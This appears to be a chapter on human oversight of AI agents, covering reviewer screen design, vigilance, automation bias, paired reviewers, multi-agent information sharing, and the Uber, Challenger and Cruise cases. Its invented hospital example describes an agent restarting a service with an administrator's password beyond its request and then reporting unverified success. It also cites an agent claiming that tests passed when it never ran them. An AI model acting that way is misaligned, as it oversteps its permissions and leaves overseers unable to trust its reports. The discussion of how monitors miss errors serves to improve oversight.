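A screen also influences what reviewers think their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with three people experienced in grading psychology or computer science work. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began to regrade every answer themselves, which they later called inefficient. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

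The groups then designed better screens on paper. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that nobody would feel obliged to judge each one. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four wanted to sort or group the answers and concentrate on a few, such as those with no marks or full marks. Other ideas were to start with the answers the system was least certain about, or with students who had narrowly failed.

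Faas and colleagues grouped these wishes into four needs: to understand one's role, to understand what the AI system can do and how it decides, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues and the system. They combined these needs with a model from work psychology to produce twelve points for designers to consider, including variety, workload and feedback on what an intervention changed. Reviewers' motivation matters because bored people check badly, but the workshops did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

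Some of the ideas could make errors harder to find. Without an accept button, the log looks the same whether somebody checked an answer or nobody opened it, unless the screen records what people open. Sorting answers with the least certain first puts the system's confident mistakes last. A reviewer who looks only for students who failed unfairly will miss marks that are too generous. One group gave its system the form of a dancing penguin, and Faas and colleagues warn that treating an AI system as a colleague can lead people to rely on it too much.

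### What to put on the reviewer's screen

Four additions to the usual trace seem worthwhile: the agent's assumptions, the evidence for each claim, a list of what nobody checked, and the actual state of the world. In the invented hospital example, Okafor asked an agent to find out why 14 scans were missing, and the agent restarted a service with an administrator's password. Suppose its closing report reads "Fixed. The missing scans have arrived." The screen could show the following.

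| Part of the screen | Content for this run |
|---|---|
| Request | Find out why 14 scans are missing |
| Assumption | Permission to find the cause included permission to fix it |
| Evidence for "Fixed" | Entry 6, a restart from the administrator's account |
| Evidence for "The missing scans have arrived" | None: the agent did not compare the lists again |
| Not checked | Whether the restart interrupted other transfers |
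| Actual state | The server's own list shows 11 of the 14 scans |

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the list of assumptions, and two in the second study used it to find errors. Such a list could have drawn attention to the aquarium's resident prices. But the new screen in the third study also listed assumptions, and reviewers caught no more errors with it. The researchers wrote those lists by hand, and an agent that never considers whether a family lives nearby is unlikely to list that the family does as an assumption. A short list is therefore weak evidence that the agent made few assumptions.

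Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the step that verified it. A screen could mark any outcome that no step verified. A simple rule would have caught the claim that all tests passed, because the log contained no test run.

Less clear-cut claims need judgement, which is risky to automate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge claims that their simple rules could not match to the log. In a sample of 99, the model counted 66 as supported, but a person reading the same logs found support for only 29 of those. A stronger model may do better, but until someone tests one, automatic links between claims and log entries could add false reassurance, because reviewers already tend to trust an answer when they see evidence beside it.

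Some user feedback supports showing what nobody checked. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays suggested unjustified confidence. A test result could similarly list which requirements the tests cover. Comparing the plan with the log would reveal planned steps that never happened, but this comparison belongs in the background. Departing from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code, so alerts about it would mostly be noise.

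A screen should also list every irreversible command, such as a bulk deletion, even if the rest of the summary is short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 such commands among 355,942 actions, or about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to review them all.

Checking the actual state is the only one of the four additions that can expose an error missing from the trace. The hand-made displays in the second and third Magentic-UI studies showed a requirement as met whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong. The new screen would therefore have put a green tick beside the item missing from the cart, whereas a program that read the cart itself would have found two items instead of three.

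An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives this approach some support. They had agents produce 15 files from an invented patient's records. When some files were missing, a second model audited the workspace by comparing the task with both the files and the transcript, then gave the agent instructions on what to fix. For one small model, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% after a single audit, probably because the system had blocked some of the agent's attempts to save files. The scoring checked only that the files existed, not whether their contents were right.

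A program can easily count files, scans or items in a cart after every run. Open-ended research is much harder to check this way. In the third Magentic-UI study, every participant thought the agent had not searched thoroughly enough on at least one task. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but had no real way to check that the search was complete.

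## How well people notice rare failures, alone and in pairs

A program can count the items in a cart, but a person still has to judge whether a search was thorough or an explanation plausible. Most of the runs that person reads will be fine. People are bad at finding rare failures, partly because their attention fades and partly because they miss a larger share of things that seldom appear. The usual remedy is to add a second reviewer, but how much that helps depends on whether the two check independently.

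### Attention over a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a study in which people watched a pointer step around a clock face and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as the session went on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit is based on studies of this kind.

The finding applies best to people who watch live. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Someone who watches an agent's browser while it works is in much the same position as Mackworth's volunteers, but a reviewer with a stored trace can look again.

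For that second kind of work, the evidence of a decline is mixed. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people took about an hour to search 320 still images for rare targets, and they spent less time per image as they went on. In one experiment they found about as many targets at the end as at the start, and in another they found somewhat fewer in the last quarter. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), people who monitored an automated process alone checked it slightly more often as a 48-minute session went on. Short shifts are therefore a sensible rule for live monitoring, but they probably help less when people review finished runs.

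### Why people miss what they rarely see

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn and cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

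Part of the effect is reasonable behaviour. The threshold rule for alerts demands stronger evidence when bad events are rarer, and a person who simply wants to make as few mistakes as possible will behave the same way. Suppose each case gives a reviewer an impression of badness, $x$. Among harmless cases $x$ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and among bad cases it varies around 3 by the same amount. To minimise the total number of errors, she should report a case when

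$$x > \frac{3}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $p$ is the share of cases that are bad. If half the cases are bad, the threshold is 1.5 and she misses 7% of them. If 1% are bad, the threshold is 3.03 and she misses 51%, although she sees just as well as before.

In this model, giving misses more weight reduces them. If she treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold at 1% goes back to 1.5 and she again misses only 7%, but she also reports 7% of the harmless cases. Real people shift in the same direction, but not as far. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that rarity influenced their search more strongly than reward did. People also get into the habit of answering "nothing here" too quickly, and a change in payoffs may not break that habit.

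A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how precisely she knows what she is looking for. In *How did I miss that?*, twelve people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in a broader category. When the broad targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific ones. When both kinds were equally common, people missed 23% of the broad targets and 9% of the specific ones. An overseer told to look for leaked passwords "and anything else unusual" has a very similar task, and she is probably more likely to miss something unusual than a leaked password.

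Errors are usually more common than this in recent experiments with AI output. They occurred in half the cases in the third Magentic-UI study and in a third of the cases in Dissanayake's programming experiment, and people still missed many of them. A team whose agents fail once in a hundred runs would probably miss a larger share. Neither experiment varied how often errors occurred, so the size of the difference is unknown.

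A team has a second reason to filter out false alerts, because people tend to miss failures that are rare. When more of the alerts are true, reviewers regularly find real failures, which should make them better at spotting them. Planted test errors help partly for the same reason.

### What a reliable aid does to the person using it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other information. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other evidence contradicts it.

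Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, compared how often people missed events with and without an automated aid. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer, tracking a target, watching gauges and pressing buttons at points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

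The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.9 of them on average, even though they knew that the gauges and map were always right and the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. A hospital that measured total accuracy would correctly conclude that its head-scan tool helps. But that number would not show that, when the tool doesn't flag a bleed, radiologists now miss bleeds they would have caught before.

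Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explain such complacency as a learned way of directing attention. People who check a highly reliable system almost never find anything wrong, so they look elsewhere. This suggests that oversight will weaken as AI systems improve, but fewer errors can still get through overall. If a system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the share of errors its reviewer catches falls from 80% to 40%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error drops from 0.2% to 0.06%. The danger is greater if the few remaining errors are much more harmful than the old ones, or if the system suddenly gets worse while the reviewer still has the habits she learned when it was reliable.

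### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is a well-documented case of one person asked to watch a system that usually works, although the car was an early prototype and its particular faults are outdated.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a collision between a pedestrian and a modified Volvo under computer control, with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's summary page, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, it happened shortly before 10 p.m. on a dry, lit road. Uber relied on the operator to stay attentive and intervene if the system failed. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while the computer was driving.

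She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the abstract of the NTSB report, so a long watch alone can't explain why she wasn't looking. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.

| Time before impact | What the system did | Distance left at 40 mph |
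|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian | 100 metres |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised that a collision was imminent | 21 metres |
| About 0.2 seconds | Alerted the operator that the car was slowing down | 4 metres |

The time of detection comes from the NTSB's findings as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, and the time the system recognised the emergency comes from Smart Cities Dive. The time of the alert is less certain because it comes from *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article. *Blind Spot* also reports that Uber's developers had disabled the system's own emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically.

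For more than four seconds, the car tracked something and kept reclassifying it without alerting the operator. An attentive driver could have used that time, but nobody can react to an alert in a fifth of a second. However, a car that sounded an alarm for every uncertain classification might have produced so many false alarms that its operators ignored them. Uber later improved the classification instead, and told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

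A second operator might have seen Herzberg, though the experiments on pairs give limited reason for confidence. She might also have noticed her colleague's phone and told her to put it away. The phone use would have been easier to notice because a person watching a video can be seen doing so for minutes, while Herzberg was in view for only seconds.

Robotaxis in commercial service now often run with nobody in the driver's seat, and remote staff mainly help when a car sends a request. People then don't have to watch roads where nothing happens, but the car's software has to detect when help is needed. In the Tempe crash, the software did not detect this until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

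### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and miss errors independently. Both will miss a given error with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so together they catch 96%.

Two things can spoil this. Each reviewer may relax because the other is there, and they may miss the same errors. If each misses a share $q$ of errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

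$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss a failure if their misses are independent. The second term is the extra overlap between their misses. It is zero when $\rho$ is 0 and raises the total to $q$ when $\rho$ is 1, because the second reviewer then catches nothing that the first missed. The table shows what the pair catches.

| | Misses independent | Misses correlate at 0.5 |
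|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer catches 80% | 96% | 88% |
| Each reviewer relaxes to 65% | 88% | 76% |

In the bottom right corner, the pair misses 24% of errors, which is worse than one careful reviewer. The pair still does better than that reviewer if its members have only relaxed, or if they only tend to miss the same errors. Once both have relaxed to the point of catching 65% of errors each, the pair does worse than the single reviewer if the correlation between their misses is above about 0.34.

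Correlations of this size can arise between people who never speak to each other. Suppose four errors in five are easy, and each reviewer catches 95% of those but only 20% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. Two such reviewers would together catch 87% of errors, and their misses would correlate at 0.56 because both miss mostly the hard ones.

Adding still more people can make detection worse. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. If the loss is 15 percentage points per added person and misses are independent, reviewers who would each catch 80% of failures alone catch about 88% as a pair or trio, 82% as a group of four and 67% as a group of five.

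### What pairs did in experiments

In another experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students did the same flying task alone and 96 did it in pairs, all with the automated aid. In each pair, a pilot pressed all the buttons while a co-pilot watched the same screen and did multiplication problems. Across the whole experiment, they made on average 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each kind. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

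Pairs would have done much better if their members had watched independently. If one person misses an average of 1.85 of six events, two independent people should both miss the same event only about 0.6 times in six, and a difference that large would almost certainly have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Explaining the two kinds of error to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't reduce omission errors.

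Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out that Skitka's group did not measure how much each person checked, so it is hard to say why the second person added so little. The leading explanation is social loafing, putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone. Domeinski and colleagues tested for it in 2007 by recording people's checks of an automated process. People who believed a crewmate shared the job checked less often than people working alone, and ran a higher risk of missing failures. The experiment did not compare a pair's combined performance with one person's.

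Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared people who checked an automated system alone with people who did so in pairs. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing three tasks at once. One task was to check the automated system's decisions, and a full check meant opening two readings. Participants who shared this task knew that only the team's result would count.

| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 |
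|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| Both members of a pair, combined | 125 |
| Two independent people, each as diligent as someone alone (calculated) | 137 |

On these figures, loafing removed about half of what the second person could have added. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey go too far in concluding that it can cancel the whole gain. They rely on the difference between 125 and 112 not being statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real gain of that size. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how often people looked, not what they would have found.

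Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. In two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. A pair's combined score was no higher than that of one person working alone. Reduced effort could explain this by itself only if people working alone found at least 89% of the failures. At lower rates, two people who missed failures independently would still find more together than one person alone, despite the 25% drop, so the pairs would also have to be missing the same failures.

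Other participants in those experiments also shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did find more failures. Promising feedback is easy, so this is the most useful result for anyone who already employs two reviewers.

### When the other reviewer is a machine

A person who checks an AI system's work is the second inspector in a pair. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others saw marks around the defects and believed that a robot arm had made the marks while inspecting each board before them. The marks were in fact scripted. They were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, then left out 5 of the last 24 defects.

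People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, compared with 3.30 for people working after the robot. Yet both groups examined about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who worked after the robot kept moving the viewing tool over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed.

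If so, reviews can get worse while their records still look perfect. A log can show that somebody opened every screenshot and spent eleven seconds on each, but not that they would have noticed an error. The evidence is fairly thin, though. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but somebody should repeat the experiment with more people.

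The robot was still well worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a person who kept all its marks and found 3.3 more would reach 98%, or 99% with full attention. People working alone found about 80%. Loafing roughly doubled the defects that got through, but only from 0.8 to 1.7 per session.

### When two inspectors did beat one

Cymek's 2024 experiments are the best evidence for second reviewers. People searched images that resembled mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared in only 10% of them. In one experiment, the second inspector did not see what the first had marked. In the other, second inspectors saw scripted marks that were presented as a partner's. These marks were correct until the last quarter, when they disappeared and left the second inspector to find nine targets unaided.

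| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, marks hidden (of 9 per quarter) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Targets found, marks shown (of 9 in the last quarter) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Seconds per image, marks shown | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| False alarms in the session, marks shown | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

With the marks hidden, inspectors did not loaf. Pairs found 71% of the targets, almost exactly the 73% predicted from the members' own scores if they worked independently. With the marks shown, second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms, but they did not do significantly worse than people working alone. First inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, seem to have worked a little harder than people working alone, although the difference fell just short of significance.

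Cymek formed the pairs by combining the results of people whose computers were not connected. In the version with marks shown, no second inspector saw marks made by a real first inspector, so 6.1 is an estimate of what such a pair might find. The pairs also spent about twice as long on each image as one person did, and nobody tested whether a single inspector with twice the time would have found as many targets.

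Other results are less favourable to pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to improve the detection of rare targets, and having two people search together did not help. In breast screening, according to Cymek, some studies found that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference or a gain outweighed by false alarms. The simulated images may have suited pairs unusually well, because a single inspector missed 60% of the targets and different people found different ones, which left many for a second inspector to find.

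### Keeping two reviewers independent

The simplest rule is that each reviewer records a verdict before seeing the other's. Cymek describes two earlier experiments on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, in which second inspectors checked substantially less if they saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, but not if they saw no ratings. One study of real mammography also found that detection improved marginally, and false alarms rose slightly, when the second radiologist did not know the first one's diagnosis.

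The same rule can apply to an AI system's verdict. A radiologist could read the scan before seeing the tool's marks, and a developer could examine an agent's work before reading its closing report. This takes longer and gives up the tool's help in deciding where to look, so a team could do it for a random sample of cases. Comparing the results with ordinary reviews would show how much its reviewers rely on the AI.

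Reviewers also need to know that someone will check their individual results. The log should record each reviewer's verdict under her own name, and she should later learn which errors she missed. If the log records only "reviewed by the safety team", it removes the incentive that restored the pairs' advantage in Cymek's 2018 experiments.

Neither rule helps with errors that are hard for everyone to notice. To catch those, the reviewers need different evidence or different knowledge. In the invented hospital example, two engineers who read the agent's trace separately might both accept that a restart fixed the missing scans. If one of them instead compared the scanner's list with the server's, that engineer would find three scans still missing, however persuasive the agent's account was. Sometimes it is better to split the work completely, because a person who is solely responsible for the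 network log can't assume that somebody else has read it.

Finally, the team must decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. All the figures for pairs here assume that one reviewer's objection is enough to act on. If both must object, two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors will together stop only 64%, fewer than either would alone. Acting on a single objection causes more false alarms, as it did in Cymek's experiments. A third person can identify those if the objection reaches her and the more senior reviewer can't overrule it.

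## How errors stay hidden when each member sees a part

Reviewers who look at different evidence are less likely to miss the same errors, but somebody has to combine the evidence. If nobody does, a team can miss a fault that its members together know enough to recognise.

### How a ship's crew catches its own errors

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes navigation teams aboard US Navy ships that combined their evidence well. One person can navigate in open water, but near a harbour it takes a team. Some members sight landmarks through a telescope and read off the bearing, or direction, of each as three digits. Another member, the plotter, draws each bearing as a line on the chart and marks the ship's position where the lines meet. The people, instruments and chart produce the position together, with no one person working it out alone. Hutchins calls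 this distributed cognition.

Two lines are enough to give a position, but the crew takes three. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes it bigger. A 5° error in the bearing to a landmark two nautical miles away moves the line by about 320 metres. The plotter can't tell from the triangle which bearing is wrong, but a large triangle is a reason to check.

Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report that these teams made surprisingly many errors and corrected virtually all of them. To detect an error, they argue, a person needs four things:

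- access to the error or to some sign of it
- enough knowledge to expect a different result
- attention
- a perspective from which the error stands out

To a bearing taker, a bearing can be just three digits on a scale, while the plotter has to turn it into a direction and may see at once if it makes no sense.

The teams' knowledge also overlaps, apparently by accident. Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting, so the person who receives a number has usually done the job of the person who sent it. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watches the work. An AI team has no such overlap if its security responder has never run an agent and its engineer has never investigated a break-in.

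"Virtually all" may be an overestimate, because the researchers could count only the errors that they or the crew noticed. Navigation is also unusually easy to check, since the landmarks are visible and the crew keeps taking new bearings.

A team also works better if its members know who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. Each person remembers their own subject and whom to ask about the others. An engineer who can't interpret a network log only needs to know which responder can. But she will ask only if she suspects that the log matters, so transactive memory helps little when nobody realises there is a question to ask. It also fails when the person with the answer is away.

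### Three weak clues

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a scanner upgrade has caused a serious fault in the hospital's head-scan tool. A radiologist has overridden the tool on two small bleeds this week. An engineer has noticed that the new images arrive in a slightly different format. The safety officer has seen the average score dip. Each clue is six times likelier if the fault is real, and the clues are independent, so the odds of a fault after $k$ clues are

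$$\frac{1}{99}\times 6^k.$$

| Clues put together | Probability of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 6% |
| Two | 27% |
| All three | 69% |

If the hospital suspends the tool only when a fault is more likely than not, nobody suspends it, because each of the three people correctly believes that the tool is probably fine. Even if two of them talk, they put the probability of a fault at only 27%.

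Comparing only conclusions can make a fault harder to notice. If all three members report a 6% chance of a fault, the average is still 6%, and their agreement sounds reassuring. They need to share the clues themselves, or at least how far each clue moved their estimate from the original 1%.

Sharing can also reduce a member's worry. Suppose each clue turns up after 60% of faulty upgrades and 10% of sound ones. If the radiologist learns that her two colleagues looked for their clues and found nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 6% to 1.2%.

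On the same figures, only 22% of faulty upgrades produce all three clues, so even if members shared every clue, most faults would stay below the 50% threshold. But if a faulty tool does 20 times as much harm as a needless suspension, the threshold rule for alerts lowers the threshold to about 5%, and one clue is enough to reach it. If one unusual group of patients caused both the overrides and the dip in scores, those two clues overlap and together provide little more evidence than one.

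### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, most groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the facts that all members shared favoured a weaker candidate, and each member had only some of the facts in the best candidate's favour. Those groups usually chose wrongly, although they could have pooled all the facts by talking. Psychologists call this distribution of facts a hidden profile.

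Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) meta-analyzed 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups mentioned about two standard deviations more shared facts than unshared ones, a very large difference. They were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

Chance explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability $p$, a fact known to $n$ people comes up with probability

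$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that everyone knows comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. If the group needs four facts that are each known to a different person, all four come up less than 1% of the time. In a group of seven, a fact that everyone knows comes up 92% of the time, but a fact that only one person knows still comes up just 30% of the time.

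Sharing the facts may not be enough, because people also have to take them seriously. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that both the discussion and the members' own thinking must be thorough and unbiased. Appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred option can help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict.

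### Teams of language models

A company might have one language model monitor the agents' traces while another monitors the network logs. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether models that each see different information can combine it.

In one of their tasks, four members choose between North Hill, East Town and West City in an emergency. All of them know seven facts, including that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

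- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the right answer is North Hill. Li and colleagues gave three tasks like this to groups of people and to teams of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

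| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right when given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams in which each model had only some of the facts averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. The best team, copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably make better teams.

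GPT-4.1 teams generally did worse as they grew, consistent with the chance calculation. They were right 51% of the time with three members and 2% with seven, although most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks. Telling the agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy on the three original tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. Li and colleagues then tried stronger measures on 18 tasks.

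| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason the favourite may be wrong, then sums up the evidence before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software discloses every agent's facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could clearly use the facts once they had them, but they failed to bring them up. The size of the improvement is less certain. With ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on these 18 tasks but 55% on the full set of 65, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference because 15 of the 18 were a random sample. Measured against 55%, full disclosure still helps a great deal, but the short protocol helps much less.

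Adding a dissenting agent was a less dependable remedy. Instructing one of four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A team that wants a dissenting agent should therefore test it with the model the team uses.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share information better. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to control communication in such teams, still treats the problem as unsolved. For now, it seems safer to give one monitor all the relevant logs if they fit, and otherwise to make separate monitors exchange specific findings.

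### When the organisation keeps the clues apart

The members of these groups could all talk to one another, but in a large organisation, departments, reporting lines and access rights limit who hears what. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, calls this structural secrecy. According to The Field Guide, it arises from the division of labour itself, because barriers between work groups and between levels of the hierarchy break up information. Even if nobody hides anything, each department can send its manager an accurate summary that leaves out the one detail another department would have recognised.

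Structural secrecy explains only part of the Challenger accident. The engineers who worked on the shuttle's boosters advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold could affect the rubber seals. Their managers heard the warning but overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan's other main idea, the normalisation of deviance, fits the managers' decision better, because each flight that survived damage to the seals made the damage seem more acceptable.

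In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. Here too the managers knew of the concern, but they refused the request for images that might have settled it. They had concluded without adequate data that repairs could wait until after landing. The shuttle broke up on its return.

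The official investigation drew on Vaughan's theory, but this is not independent support for it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the investigators' report.

### What Cruise's staff knew after the crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The next day, Cruise staff briefed several groups of officials and did not bring up the dragging with any of them.

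The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. More than 100 employees had received word of the dragging before the first briefing, but some of those who most needed to know say they had not taken it in.

| Person | What they knew before the briefings | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor at the scene | He saw and photographed a trail of blood | His photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. |
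| Director of systems integrity, an engineer | He worked out from the car's data that it had dragged her | He told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., then played officials the video without mentioning the dragging |
| Vice-president of global government affairs | She says she did not know, although she is listed as attending a 6 a.m. meeting that discussed it | She saw the car move again while showing the video to the mayor's adviser, but did not ask why |
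| Chief legal officer | He says he did not know | He attended a briefing, watched the regulators more than the video, and says he left still unaware |
| Paralegal who wrote the reports to the federal regulator | He says he did not know | He left the dragging out of the first report |

The engineer posted his 3:45 a.m. message in a chat channel that then had 77 employees in it. Cruise had set up the channel partly to establish how the crash happened, but the discussion soon turned almost entirely to news reports that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. In Seifert and Hutchins's terms, the staff had access to the fact in his message, but their attention was on the news reports.

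The full video was available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system sent no notification until all the car's data had uploaded at 6:28. Staff then posted a link in the channel. The video showed nine camera views side by side, and the dragging was visible in one of them. Several employees first watched it during the briefings, together with the officials they were supposed to inform. Internet problems probably kept some of those officials from seeing all of it.

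The written reports were wrong even though people who knew about the dragging could have corrected them. A deputy general counsel had called the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly" that morning. She was one of three people the paralegal asked to approve his first report, and none of the three discussed adding the dragging to it. Some staff thought the report had to cover only the collision. The employee who had set up the reporting system disagreed but was on holiday, so Cruise's transactive memory failed.

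Before the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues in one message whether there were any updates on the incident and how the pedestrian was. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the incident database, and reported that there were no updates.

Some of the people who kept quiet knew about the dragging. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 a.m. and chose not to correct the company's public statement. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators, but it did not interview those regulators. Smith (2024) points out that GM was also the law firm's client and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with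 federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Better information sharing could have helped only the employees who didn't know about the dragging.

### Shared logs and written handovers

A shared incident log puts established facts in one place for everyone. A written handover gives whoever takes over or has to act a record of what one person knows. Both would have helped at Cruise, where each briefing had a different group of attendees and only the engineer went to all four. Neither works well when people are simply asked to write down anything important, because someone who sees only part of a problem often can't tell what matters to the others. Specific questions work better, like those in the short protocol used with the language models. In the scanner example, the radiologist's handover might look like this.

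| Question | Radiologist's entry |
|---|---|
| What have you seen that others may not have? | The tool gave low scores to two small bleeds, both after the upgrade |
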